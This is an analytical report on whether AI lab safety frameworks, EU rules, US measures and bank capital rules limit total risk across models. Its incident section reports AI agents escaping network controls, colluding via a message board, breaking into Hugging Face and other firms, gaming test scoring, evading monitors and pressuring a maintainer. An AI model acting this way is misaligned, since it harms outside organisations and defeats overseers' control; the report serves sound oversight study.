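Before the first external release of a Gemini model that is very good at hacking, Google DeepMind tests whether the model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. An alert threshold slightly below this critical level is meant to give warning before a later version reaches it. If the model reaches the critical level, staff develop safeguards, assess the residual risk and write a safety case. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance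 function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not name this body. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the update an improvement but calls its governance section thin.

A model below every threshold automatically counts as acceptable. Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the added capability could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

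If the hacking model stayed inside Google, the framework would require no safeguards against misuse by staff beyond the usual background checks and access restrictions. The rules are stricter for misalignment and automated AI research, where the same governance body must also accept the residual risk of high-risk internal uses, such as building Google's security infrastructure. Further development of the model does not need this approval.

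### The clauses closest to a total

Both companies assess risk one deployment at a time. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards are sufficient "for the proposed deployment". Google DeepMind asks whether it has sufficiently reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm from the proposed external deployment". Neither company adds the risk from a new deployment to the risk from earlier releases or other products.

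OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat each risk domain separately. Google DeepMind's safeguards aim for "an acceptable level of risk" relative only to a specific threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a threshold in each of OpenAI's three domains, but OpenAI's framework has no stricter test for a model that crosses thresholds in all three.

Three provisions come closer to limiting total risk. Under one, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". "Overall" seems to refer to risk in the world rather than OpenAI's own share, and OpenAI gives no figure for either. The condition also applies only to decisions to lower safeguards, so a new release with unchanged safeguards would not trigger it.

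Google DeepMind promises periodic reviews of misalignment risk for models that may be able to evade basic oversight. The reviews must "account for the safety implications of high-risk internal deployments". Such a review could cover several uses of a model together and detect changes between releases, but the framework does not require anyone to combine the results for different models.

The thresholds for AI research come closest to an organization-wide limit, because they partly measure the pace of progress at the company. Google DeepMind's lower research threshold applies when a model's use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. If five models together double the pace, the measurement includes the work of all five. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such acceleration will probably come from systems of models working together, but it still applies the threshold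 to individual models. It has no equivalent measure for weapons or cyberattacks.

### The case for separate decisions

A test of one model can find faults that a company-wide estimate would miss. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, describes an early version of the model that OpenAI supplied without its outer layer of biological filters. Unlike earlier models tested the same way, this version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection, and only comparing specific versions could have revealed it.

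Deciding on each deployment separately also makes responsibility clearer. At OpenAI, one executive accepts the residual risk of one deployment based on a written report. Under a shared ceiling, two teams whose models could be used to cause the same harm could argue over which of them had used up the allowance. This advantage is weaker at Google DeepMind, where the public cannot tell who makes the decision.

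A low-risk product also does not have to wait for a high-risk one. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI launched updates to GPT-5.6 with its existing safeguards. A company that had reached an organization-wide risk ceiling might have had to delay those updates, even if they added almost nothing to its total risk.

But this speed depends partly on reusing safeguards, which can lead to correlated failures. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests. If several models rely on the same filter, a method that defeats it could work on all of them, and each model's report would still cover only that model's share of the damage.

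The Hugging Face break-in showed a similar dependence in research. Afterwards, OpenAI restricted its most advanced models across its research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. If it had paused only the model responsible, other models could still have exploited the same weaknesses. OpenAI took this company-wide step outside its usual process for approving a model, and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

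### Many releases in a short time

OpenAI made several other releases in the 11 weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. On October 7, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered updates to two other models. Later that month, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a life sciences model.

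The framework applies to a new deployment if it could reach a threshold "whose corresponding risks are not addressed by an existing Safeguards Report". OpenAI includes every frontier model it plans to release and any significant change in how people can use an existing one. The dots agents could therefore require a new review. The review would examine whether the existing safeguards still suited the product, but nobody would have to calculate how much a large number of always-on agents added to the risk from Astra's other uses.

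The thresholds also don't distinguish between models that have reached the highest one. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are all Critical in cybersecurity, although OpenAI considers the two newer models its most capable at cyber tasks. Google DeepMind has only one level for cyberattacks. Once a model reaches the top level at either company, only the judgment about safeguards can reflect further increases in capability.

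That judgment often relies on comparisons with the previous model, which can be misleading when the new model is also more capable. Astra refused 91.5% of the test requests, so 8.5% got through, about a fifth of the 41% that got through with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request that got through to Astra could do more than five times as much harm, the expected harm per attempt would be higher than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

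Risk can also increase when a new model only matches its predecessor's test scores. OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". He expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow with each generation, so he sees similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

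Both frameworks partly guard against a baseline that rises with each release. OpenAI compares biological help with the tools of 2021 and research assistance with its staff's productivity in 2024. For misuse, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A new model therefore cannot avoid a threshold just because an earlier one was almost as capable. When OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, but not from its own.

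Google DeepMind also guards against small updates adding up by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment. Suppose a 5% improvement counts as material and each update adds 2 percentage points. The third update would bring the total improvement to 6%, which could lead to a new assessment. If the company compared each version only with the one before, these updates would never lead to one.

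After the new assessment, however, the comparison starts again from the higher level. Google DeepMind can also raise an alert threshold that a model has reached if it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Its rule on safeguards leaves another gap because the general wording mentions "other publicly available models" and does not exclude earlier versions of Gemini, although one example refers to competing models from outside Google. If reviewers include earlier versions of Gemini, each release in a long series could appear to add very little.

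### Adjusting safeguards to competitors

OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for this is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind similarly says that some protections have much less value for society unless the whole industry adopts them. But a company could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be stricter than a competitor. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of harmful requests and a competitor blocks 90%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 91% and still be stricter, but nine times as many harmful requests would get through.

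How much this matters depends on whether the two companies' safeguards fail on the same requests. If every request that OpenAI newly lets through would also have succeeded with the competitor, an attacker who can use both gains nothing. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one company lets a request through rises from 10.9% to 18.1%. That would probably count as a meaningful increase, so OpenAI would need good evidence of how much the failures overlap before relying on the clause.

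Two companies that both follow OpenAI's rule cannot keep undercutting each other, because each must remain more protective than the other. A third company with weaker safeguards can still lower the minimum for both. If an even less careful developer appears later, each company could weaken its safeguards again and judge the change against a level of risk that has already risen.

Google DeepMind has fewer conditions than OpenAI. It can treat the added risk from a release as low if similarly capable models have few safeguards, and it need not announce this or keep its own safeguards stronger than competitors'. It can also accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models. But it does not list competitors' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against misalignment and automated research.

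The baseline can still rise when each company leaves its own models out of it. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind take turns releasing models, and each accepts 0.1 percentage points more yearly risk than the other's models already pose. After five releases each, yearly risk has risen by one percentage point, the same as if a single company had kept comparing its models with its own earlier ones.

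OpenAI must announce formal reductions in its required safeguards, which would help outsiders notice some of this drift. But the Safety Advisory Group already considers competitors' models in its ordinary decisions, and OpenAI does not have to announce those. *Path to Astra* based the public case for release on Astra's own protections and did not mention competitors' safeguards.

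## Break-ins during AI cybersecurity tests in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Developers run these tests before a release to decide which safeguards a model needs. They often switch off the usual safeguards so the results show the model's full ability. In a common format called capture the flag, the model must find secret information on a fictional target's computers. The model usually has no internet access during these tests.

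### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest known incident happened in July in OpenAI's test environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents that should have worked separately began leaving each other messages on an internal service. They then got past the controls on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that agents also entered other outside systems, including a Modal Labs customer's.

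The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two groups found about 1,200 agents using the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could pass off illegitimate answers as genuine. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

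OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's technical report says a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The company did not connect its models to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, a week after the main attack.

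### The tests built by Irregular

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used Irregular, an outside firm that builds and runs security tests. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the companies' models did not have to get past any barrier.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Opus 4.7 took data from a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and the research model broke into an unrelated company after scanning about 9,000 targets. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

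Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google confirmed similar break-ins on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May and stopped each time it identified the company as real.

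### What the 141,006 runs were

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs (each run is one attempt at an exercise), or about 2.1 per 100,000. If runs failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one incident would be about 2% in a test with 1,000 runs and 95% across all 141,006.

However, this may be the wrong denominator. Anthropic described the runs as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and did not say how many had a working connection. The table shows how much the rate would change with two smaller totals, which are illustrations, not estimates.

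| Runs with a working connection | Incidents per 100,000 | Runs with a break-in per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 |

The last column is twice as high because the three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company.

The review also missed a set of connected runs, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. The January incident was among them, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic did not say how many runs the search had missed, so outsiders cannot calculate a new rate.

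Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for closer review, and Anthropic found no other incidents as serious. The four incidents amount to less than one per 100 million records, but that rate is a poor measure of the danger of hacking tests.

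The rate of 2.1 per 100,000 also depends on how the tests are set up. Anthropic later simulated a misconfigured exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted targets. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are probably too high for ordinary tests, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior. Still, the gap between them and the original rate suggests that few of the original runs had both an open connection and a task that Claude could not complete as intended. A few more faulty exercises could therefore cause many more break-ins, even if the models stayed the same.

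Counting runs is also a poor way to measure exposure, because a single run can give a model time to try many targets. The runs involved in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### Why the runs were not independent

The formula for independent failures does not apply when one configuration fault affects many runs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a testing firm leaves a connection open for all of a company's 100,000 runs. Each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in if the connection is open, and no chance if it is closed. The company should expect one break-in on average. The independent formula would put the chance of at least one break-in at 63%, but the true chance is about 10%, and the company should expect about ten break-ins if the connection is open.

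The fault also affected several developers. Irregular told Sabin that the security issues in Google's case had also led to incidents with other companies' models. Even a perfect total of each company's own risk would not have shown that one supplier's mistake could affect all of them.

At OpenAI, the runs became linked in another way, because agents shared what they learned. One agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts and gave them to the rest, which made another break-in more likely than when the tests began. Even an accurate initial estimate of the risk from one agent working alone would then have been too low.

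The models may be another shared cause. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had also tended to explain away evidence that its targets were real and had pursued its tasks recklessly. These problems appeared to varying degrees in models trained months apart. Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents without removing these tendencies.

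### Outside the release rules

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules mainly govern release decisions, but hacking tests take place before those decisions, and some models never reach one. OpenAI (2026) said that the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype it never intended to release, and Anthropic had no plans for a general release of its research model either.

OpenAI's rule on large-scale internal use might have applied, but as of early September the company had not told Congress how it classified the models involved. Europe's reporting rules might not cover the prototype either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

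### Who was responsible

| Model developer | Who ran or built the test | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the controls |
| Anthropic | Irregular built the environments; Anthropic wrote the instructions | Open by mistake |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake |
| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake |
| Anthropic (separate UK test) | UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose |

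In August 2026, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. This test is separate from Anthropic's four incidents. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) says that an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

Responsibility could be unclear even for a single test. Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this was false. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic later said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

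There is little sign that anyone was responsible for the total risk. Anthropic had to search old records to find which runs might have been connected, and it missed some. In April it had begun a company-wide security effort that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organizations. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

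The software writer Martin Fowler thinks developers should be legally liable for such escapes. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) compares them to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Liability would give a developer a reason to track its total risk, because it would have to pay for every break-in, whichever team or contractor ran the test.

### What each kind of limit could have done

A numerical limit for each test would probably have changed nothing. If Anthropic had allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-in per run, the observed rate of 2.1 per 100,000 would have been well within the limit, even though 141,006 runs at that limit would produce 14 break-ins on average. Staff would probably also have estimated the risk as close to zero, because they believed the environments were sealed. Simply checking the connection before each test would have been more useful than limiting the test's estimated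 risk.

A company-wide count of test runs could have shown that small risks were adding up. At 2.1 break-ins per 100,000 runs, a limit of one expected break-in a year would have allowed Anthropic about 47,000 runs a year. The count would have needed to include every run that could reach the internet if one control failed, because counting only runs with known internet access would have missed those where the connection was open by mistake. If the total had been large, Anthropic might have paid for a second control.

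A technical barrier shared by all tests can protect every run, including those that nobody has counted. If it fails, however, it can fail for all of them. OpenAI had such a barrier, but many research jobs shared access to an internal service for installing software, and the agents used that service to reach the internet.

A second layer of protection helps most if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews records afterward, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Claude's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same bad reasoning that accompanied the attack would therefore also have weakened the monitoring. A network block would not have this weakness, because it does not depend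 on the model's reasoning.

Monitoring also needs someone with the authority and willingness to act on its alerts. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But staff had received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. For internal tests, it added a filter that blocks attempts to escape or use unexpected internet access, ends the task and alerts a person.

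Organizations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to the following practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should confirm that the exercise is solvable, since an impossible task can lead a model to look for a solution outside the exercise. They should forbid internet access in the instructions rather than say that there is none, because that may be false.

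OpenAI restricted access to the research prototype. As part of wider changes to monitoring and training, it also began separating high-risk work from the internet with two independent layers of network controls. It is defining who can stop a test or approve its restart, and building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type across the company. With those tools, OpenAI could respond to a fault shared by several tests much faster than by deciding on each test separately.

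Google contacted the affected organizations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues on its side. The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI described do not include a ceiling on the total risk from testing.

### What critics in Congress still wanted to know

In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). On September 2, Representative Greg Casar, who led the effort, called both companies' replies insufficient.

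Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic to ask which models, types of test and time period the 141,006 runs covered. He also asked who, if anyone, had reviewed network logs, and how often internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. Anthropic answered some of his other questions in its September report, where it disclosed the January incident, published the Mythos 5 record and described follow-up experiments.

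In the letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) said the company had declined to count the times its models had gained unauthorized internet access during training and testing. Casar also said OpenAI had not addressed reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, or explained whether it had found every unauthorized action. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how many more break-ins to expect as testing grows.

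## European rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the companies' own frameworks. For high-risk AI systems, it requires the company that puts a system on the market (the "provider") to judge each individual risk and the system's "overall" risk. A voluntary code for the most advanced general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, contains a similar test. "Overall" most plausibly refers to the combined risks of a single system or model, so neither test creates an organization-wide risk ceiling.

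### Two levels of acceptance for high-risk systems

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable (*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk tier includes many systems for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text of the rule on risk management, requires the provider of such a system to judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the "overall residual risk of the high-risk AI systems" are both acceptable.

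Suppose a hiring tool has five hazards, such as biased rankings and leaked personal data, and each has a 1% yearly chance of causing serious harm. A provider that accepts up to 1% per hazard and 3% overall would accept each hazard but might have to reject the tool, because the total could reach 5%. The overall limit also prevents a provider from getting a large hazard accepted by listing it as several small ones.

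Article 9 probably does not refer to the total risk from everything a provider sells, although the plural "systems" could suggest this. The rest of the article describes risk management as a process that runs through the life of "a high-risk AI system" and ties test thresholds to that system's intended purpose. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it may not cover a harm that arises only because thousands of employers use the same tool.

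Article 9 does not set a level at which risk becomes acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original version of the article's risk-reduction test unworkable. It argued that lawmakers should let providers consider reasonableness, costs and benefits, and should also require guidance from regulators and involve affected groups more. The final text requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", but they must still decide how much remaining risk is too much.

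### How the Code of Practice judges a model

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Companies that sign the Code commit to the following process.

The provider first identifies the risks (Measure 2.1). For every model, it must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then develops scenarios for each risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" (Measure 3.4), so a signatory's ratings, like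 Anthropic's, may be impossible to add up.

For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, and can also use other metrics, such as risk estimates (Measure 4.1). For other systemic risks, it can choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so a company using the same scale would have to add one once its model reached Critical.

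When the provider applies these criteria, it must include a safety margin to allow for later improvements in capability, tests that understate what a model can do, and people getting around safeguards. Suppose a tier starts at a score of 100 and a model scores 80. If the provider thinks the test could understate the model's ability by 15 points and expects later improvements to add another 10, it should treat the model as having reached the tier.

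The provider then decides whether each systemic risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. If they are, it can proceed with developing, releasing or using the model (Measure 4.2). If they are not, or soon will not be, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

This commitment covers development as well as release, but the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market and when later changes undermine the assessment's conclusions. During development, the provider need only run lighter tests at points it chooses. A prototype that a company never intends to release, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack, might never get a full assessment.

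### What "overall" covers

The Code does not define "overall systemic risk", but the term is best read as all the systemic risks from one model, across all its versions. The commitment on acceptance concerns "the systemic risks stemming from the model", and according to the glossary, a model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that "in aggregate" create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

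A provider can therefore judge a chatbot and a coding assistant separately only if they are different models, rather than versions of one model. A family of similar models counts as one model only if its members are versions of the same model. The glossary has no test for when an updated version becomes a new model.

The Code's examples of when a framework needs reassessment refer to unacceptable risks from "at least one" model, which implies a separate judgment for each model. Other passages could support a wider reading. The purpose of a provider's safety framework is to keep the risks from its "models", in the plural, acceptable, and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. A provider can also write one report for several models if it cannot explain its work on one without the others, but this report only documents the separate judgments.

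The Code takes some account of a provider's other products. It lists a model's interactions with other AI systems and its number of users as possible sources of risk. If one agent reads outside email and another makes payments, a provider assessing either agent's model should consider what could happen when the two agents are connected. The provider does not have to add up the risks that the two models pose independently.

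### Ten models that each pass

Suppose a provider accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe from each model, with all of that model's risks combined. If it releases ten models at this limit and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6% a year, even though every model passes the acceptance test. If the ten were versions of one model, the 1% limit would apply to all ten combined. Whether a product counts as a new model or a new version could therefore change the total permitted risk almost tenfold.

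The real total might be much lower if all ten models offered the same help to the same attackers, but the Code does not require the provider to check whether they do.

A provider does not have to reassess its earlier models just because it releases another one. It must update its report on a model when changes in the model's capabilities, use or connections to other systems undermine the case for accepting its risks. It must also normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months. Rapid growth in the use of one model could trigger an update, but the same growth spread over ten models might not. The provider must also tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, if a model materially changes the wider "systemic risk landscape". The examples given of such changes are technical advances, such as a much more efficient design, rather than an increase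 in the number of models.

The Code relaxes some duties for models that are no more dangerous than existing ones. A provider can compare a new model with a "safe reference model", usually one that has already passed the full process. If the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and creates no materially different danger, the provider can skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of its report. This saves work, but providers compare each model individually, so the tenth such model might add as much risk as the first while receiving less scrutiny.

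These comparisons can also link the assessments of several models. If nine models rely on one reference model and new evidence shows that the reference model was unsafe, all nine lose their justification for lighter treatment. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be grounds for reopening an assessment, which partly guards against such shared failures.

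### What the rules fix and what the provider chooses

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance, so a provider that does not sign can use other methods. The Code sets most of the procedure for signatories but not how much risk is acceptable.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the provider chooses |
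|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four compulsory risks and a search for others | Which other risks count as systemic |
| Estimating risks | Probability and severity of harm | Numbers, words or a mixture |
| Setting tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Adding a safety margin | The kinds of uncertainty to consider | The size of the margin |
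| Judging overall risk | It must be acceptable before the provider proceeds | The acceptable level and how to combine risks |

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set their criteria in advance, which prevents them from adjusting the level to suit a release decision. However, a provider can revise its framework between models if it explains the change and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. The framework must remain at least state of the art, which should make a looser limit harder to justify, but the Code has no numerical limit to check the revision against.

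### Who should set the level

The main argument for letting providers set the acceptable level of risk is that they know their models and safeguards better than a regulator does, and methods for estimating risk are still developing. A fixed number could quickly become outdated or favor the company with the most optimistic estimate. Requiring each provider to justify its own criteria lets the AI Office compare approaches before it settles on one.

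The case for having a regulator set risk limits is that most of the people who would suffer the harm do not choose the limits. A provider gains revenue from a release but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has a reason to accept more risk than the public would. Two companies can also set different limits for the same danger. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued for regulators' guidance on high-risk systems, but the argument is at least as strong for general-purpose models, whose failures could affect far more people.

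The disagreement depends partly on whether the AI Office has the expertise to choose a sensible level. When the Code came out, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier AI developments.

The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to focus on the most advanced models. That would keep the work manageable, but any total based on these reports would then leave out the risks from all the other models.

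Even a risk level set by the AI Office would limit a provider's combined risk across its models only if it applied to the provider as a whole. The provider could still decide how to divide that total among its models.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains.

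Most high-risk rules, including Article 9, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat this as a general pause, and the law also added new bans. This report takes the new dates for high-risk systems from Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, and the date for the bans from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

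| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models released since August 2, 2025 | In effect and enforceable |
| General-purpose models released earlier | Not enforceable until 2027 |
| Bans on AI that generates sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | In effect since December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

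The overall test in Article 9(5) therefore does not yet bind providers, but companies that signed the Code's safety chapter have already committed to the Code's version of that test.

### California's SB 53 and the White House accord

In the United States, neither California's SB 53 nor the White House accord limits a company's combined risk. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework covering all their frontier models, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as "enterprise-wide". The law sets no substantive safety standard for releasing any single model either, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The White House accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers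 as internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies have promised to have minimum standards for the internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The board committee will receive reports from the other three layers, so it could estimate a company-wide total, but the accord does not require one.

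## Bank capital requirements and JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss

Bank capital requirements put a number on the combined risk that a company may take, which none of the AI rules above does. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agrees on international standards, and national authorities or the EU turn them into law.

### How a bank-wide limit works

Capital is money that a bank has raised from its owners or kept from past profits and never has to repay. When borrowers default, the owners lose this money first, and depositors are at risk only after it runs out. To work out how much capital a bank needs, regulators multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight, which might be 100% for a company loan and 0% for a safe government bond. The total is the bank's risk-weighted assets.

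The Basel standards require common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, to equal at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, and total capital to equal at least 8%. Banks must also hold a buffer of 2.5% in common equity or face restrictions on dividends and bonuses. The world's most important banks add a surcharge, usually between 1% and 3.5%.

Suppose a bank's total common equity requirement is 10% of risk-weighted assets, and it has $60 billion of common equity and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. It can lose $10 billion, or add $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, before it reaches the limit. Every new loan uses up some of this room, whichever department makes it. But the bank can raise its ceiling by selling new shares, since each extra $10 billion of equity allows another $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. The rule limits each bank's risk in proportion to the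 losses it can bear, so total risk in the banking system can keep growing as banks add equity.

Boards normally set a stricter limit of their own. The Financial Stability Board (2013), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published principles for doing this after the financial crisis. Under these principles, a bank's board approves a written statement of its risk appetite, which must fit within the bank's capacity to bear losses. The bank then divides this appetite into limits for business lines, legal entities and types of risk. In the example, the board might keep the ratio at 11%, which allows about $545 billion of risk-weighted assets. It could allocate risk budgets of $300 billion to lending and $150 billion to trading, and hold back the remaining $95 billion.

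Banks found it harder to divide their risk appetite among units than to set the total. When the Financial Stability Board consulted on a draft, respondents wanted to know how far they should attribute the bank's risk appetite to individual units, according to Investment Executive's *FSB strengthens risk management supervision*. PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017), which presents a 2014 industry survey, describes banks' methods of implementing the frameworks as "markedly divergent". The risk management writer Norman Marks considers the concept of risk appetite flawed but accepts that many firms have to use it.

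### Where the Basel rules apply in 2026

Since January 2025, the EU has applied most of the final Basel III standards, which the Basel Committee agreed on in 2017. Banks there can still use their own models to set many risk weights, but an "output floor" keeps their risk-weighted total from falling below a set percentage of what the regulators' standard weights would produce. That percentage is 55% in 2026 and will rise to 72.5% by 2030. The EU has postponed the new rules for trading risk until January 2027.

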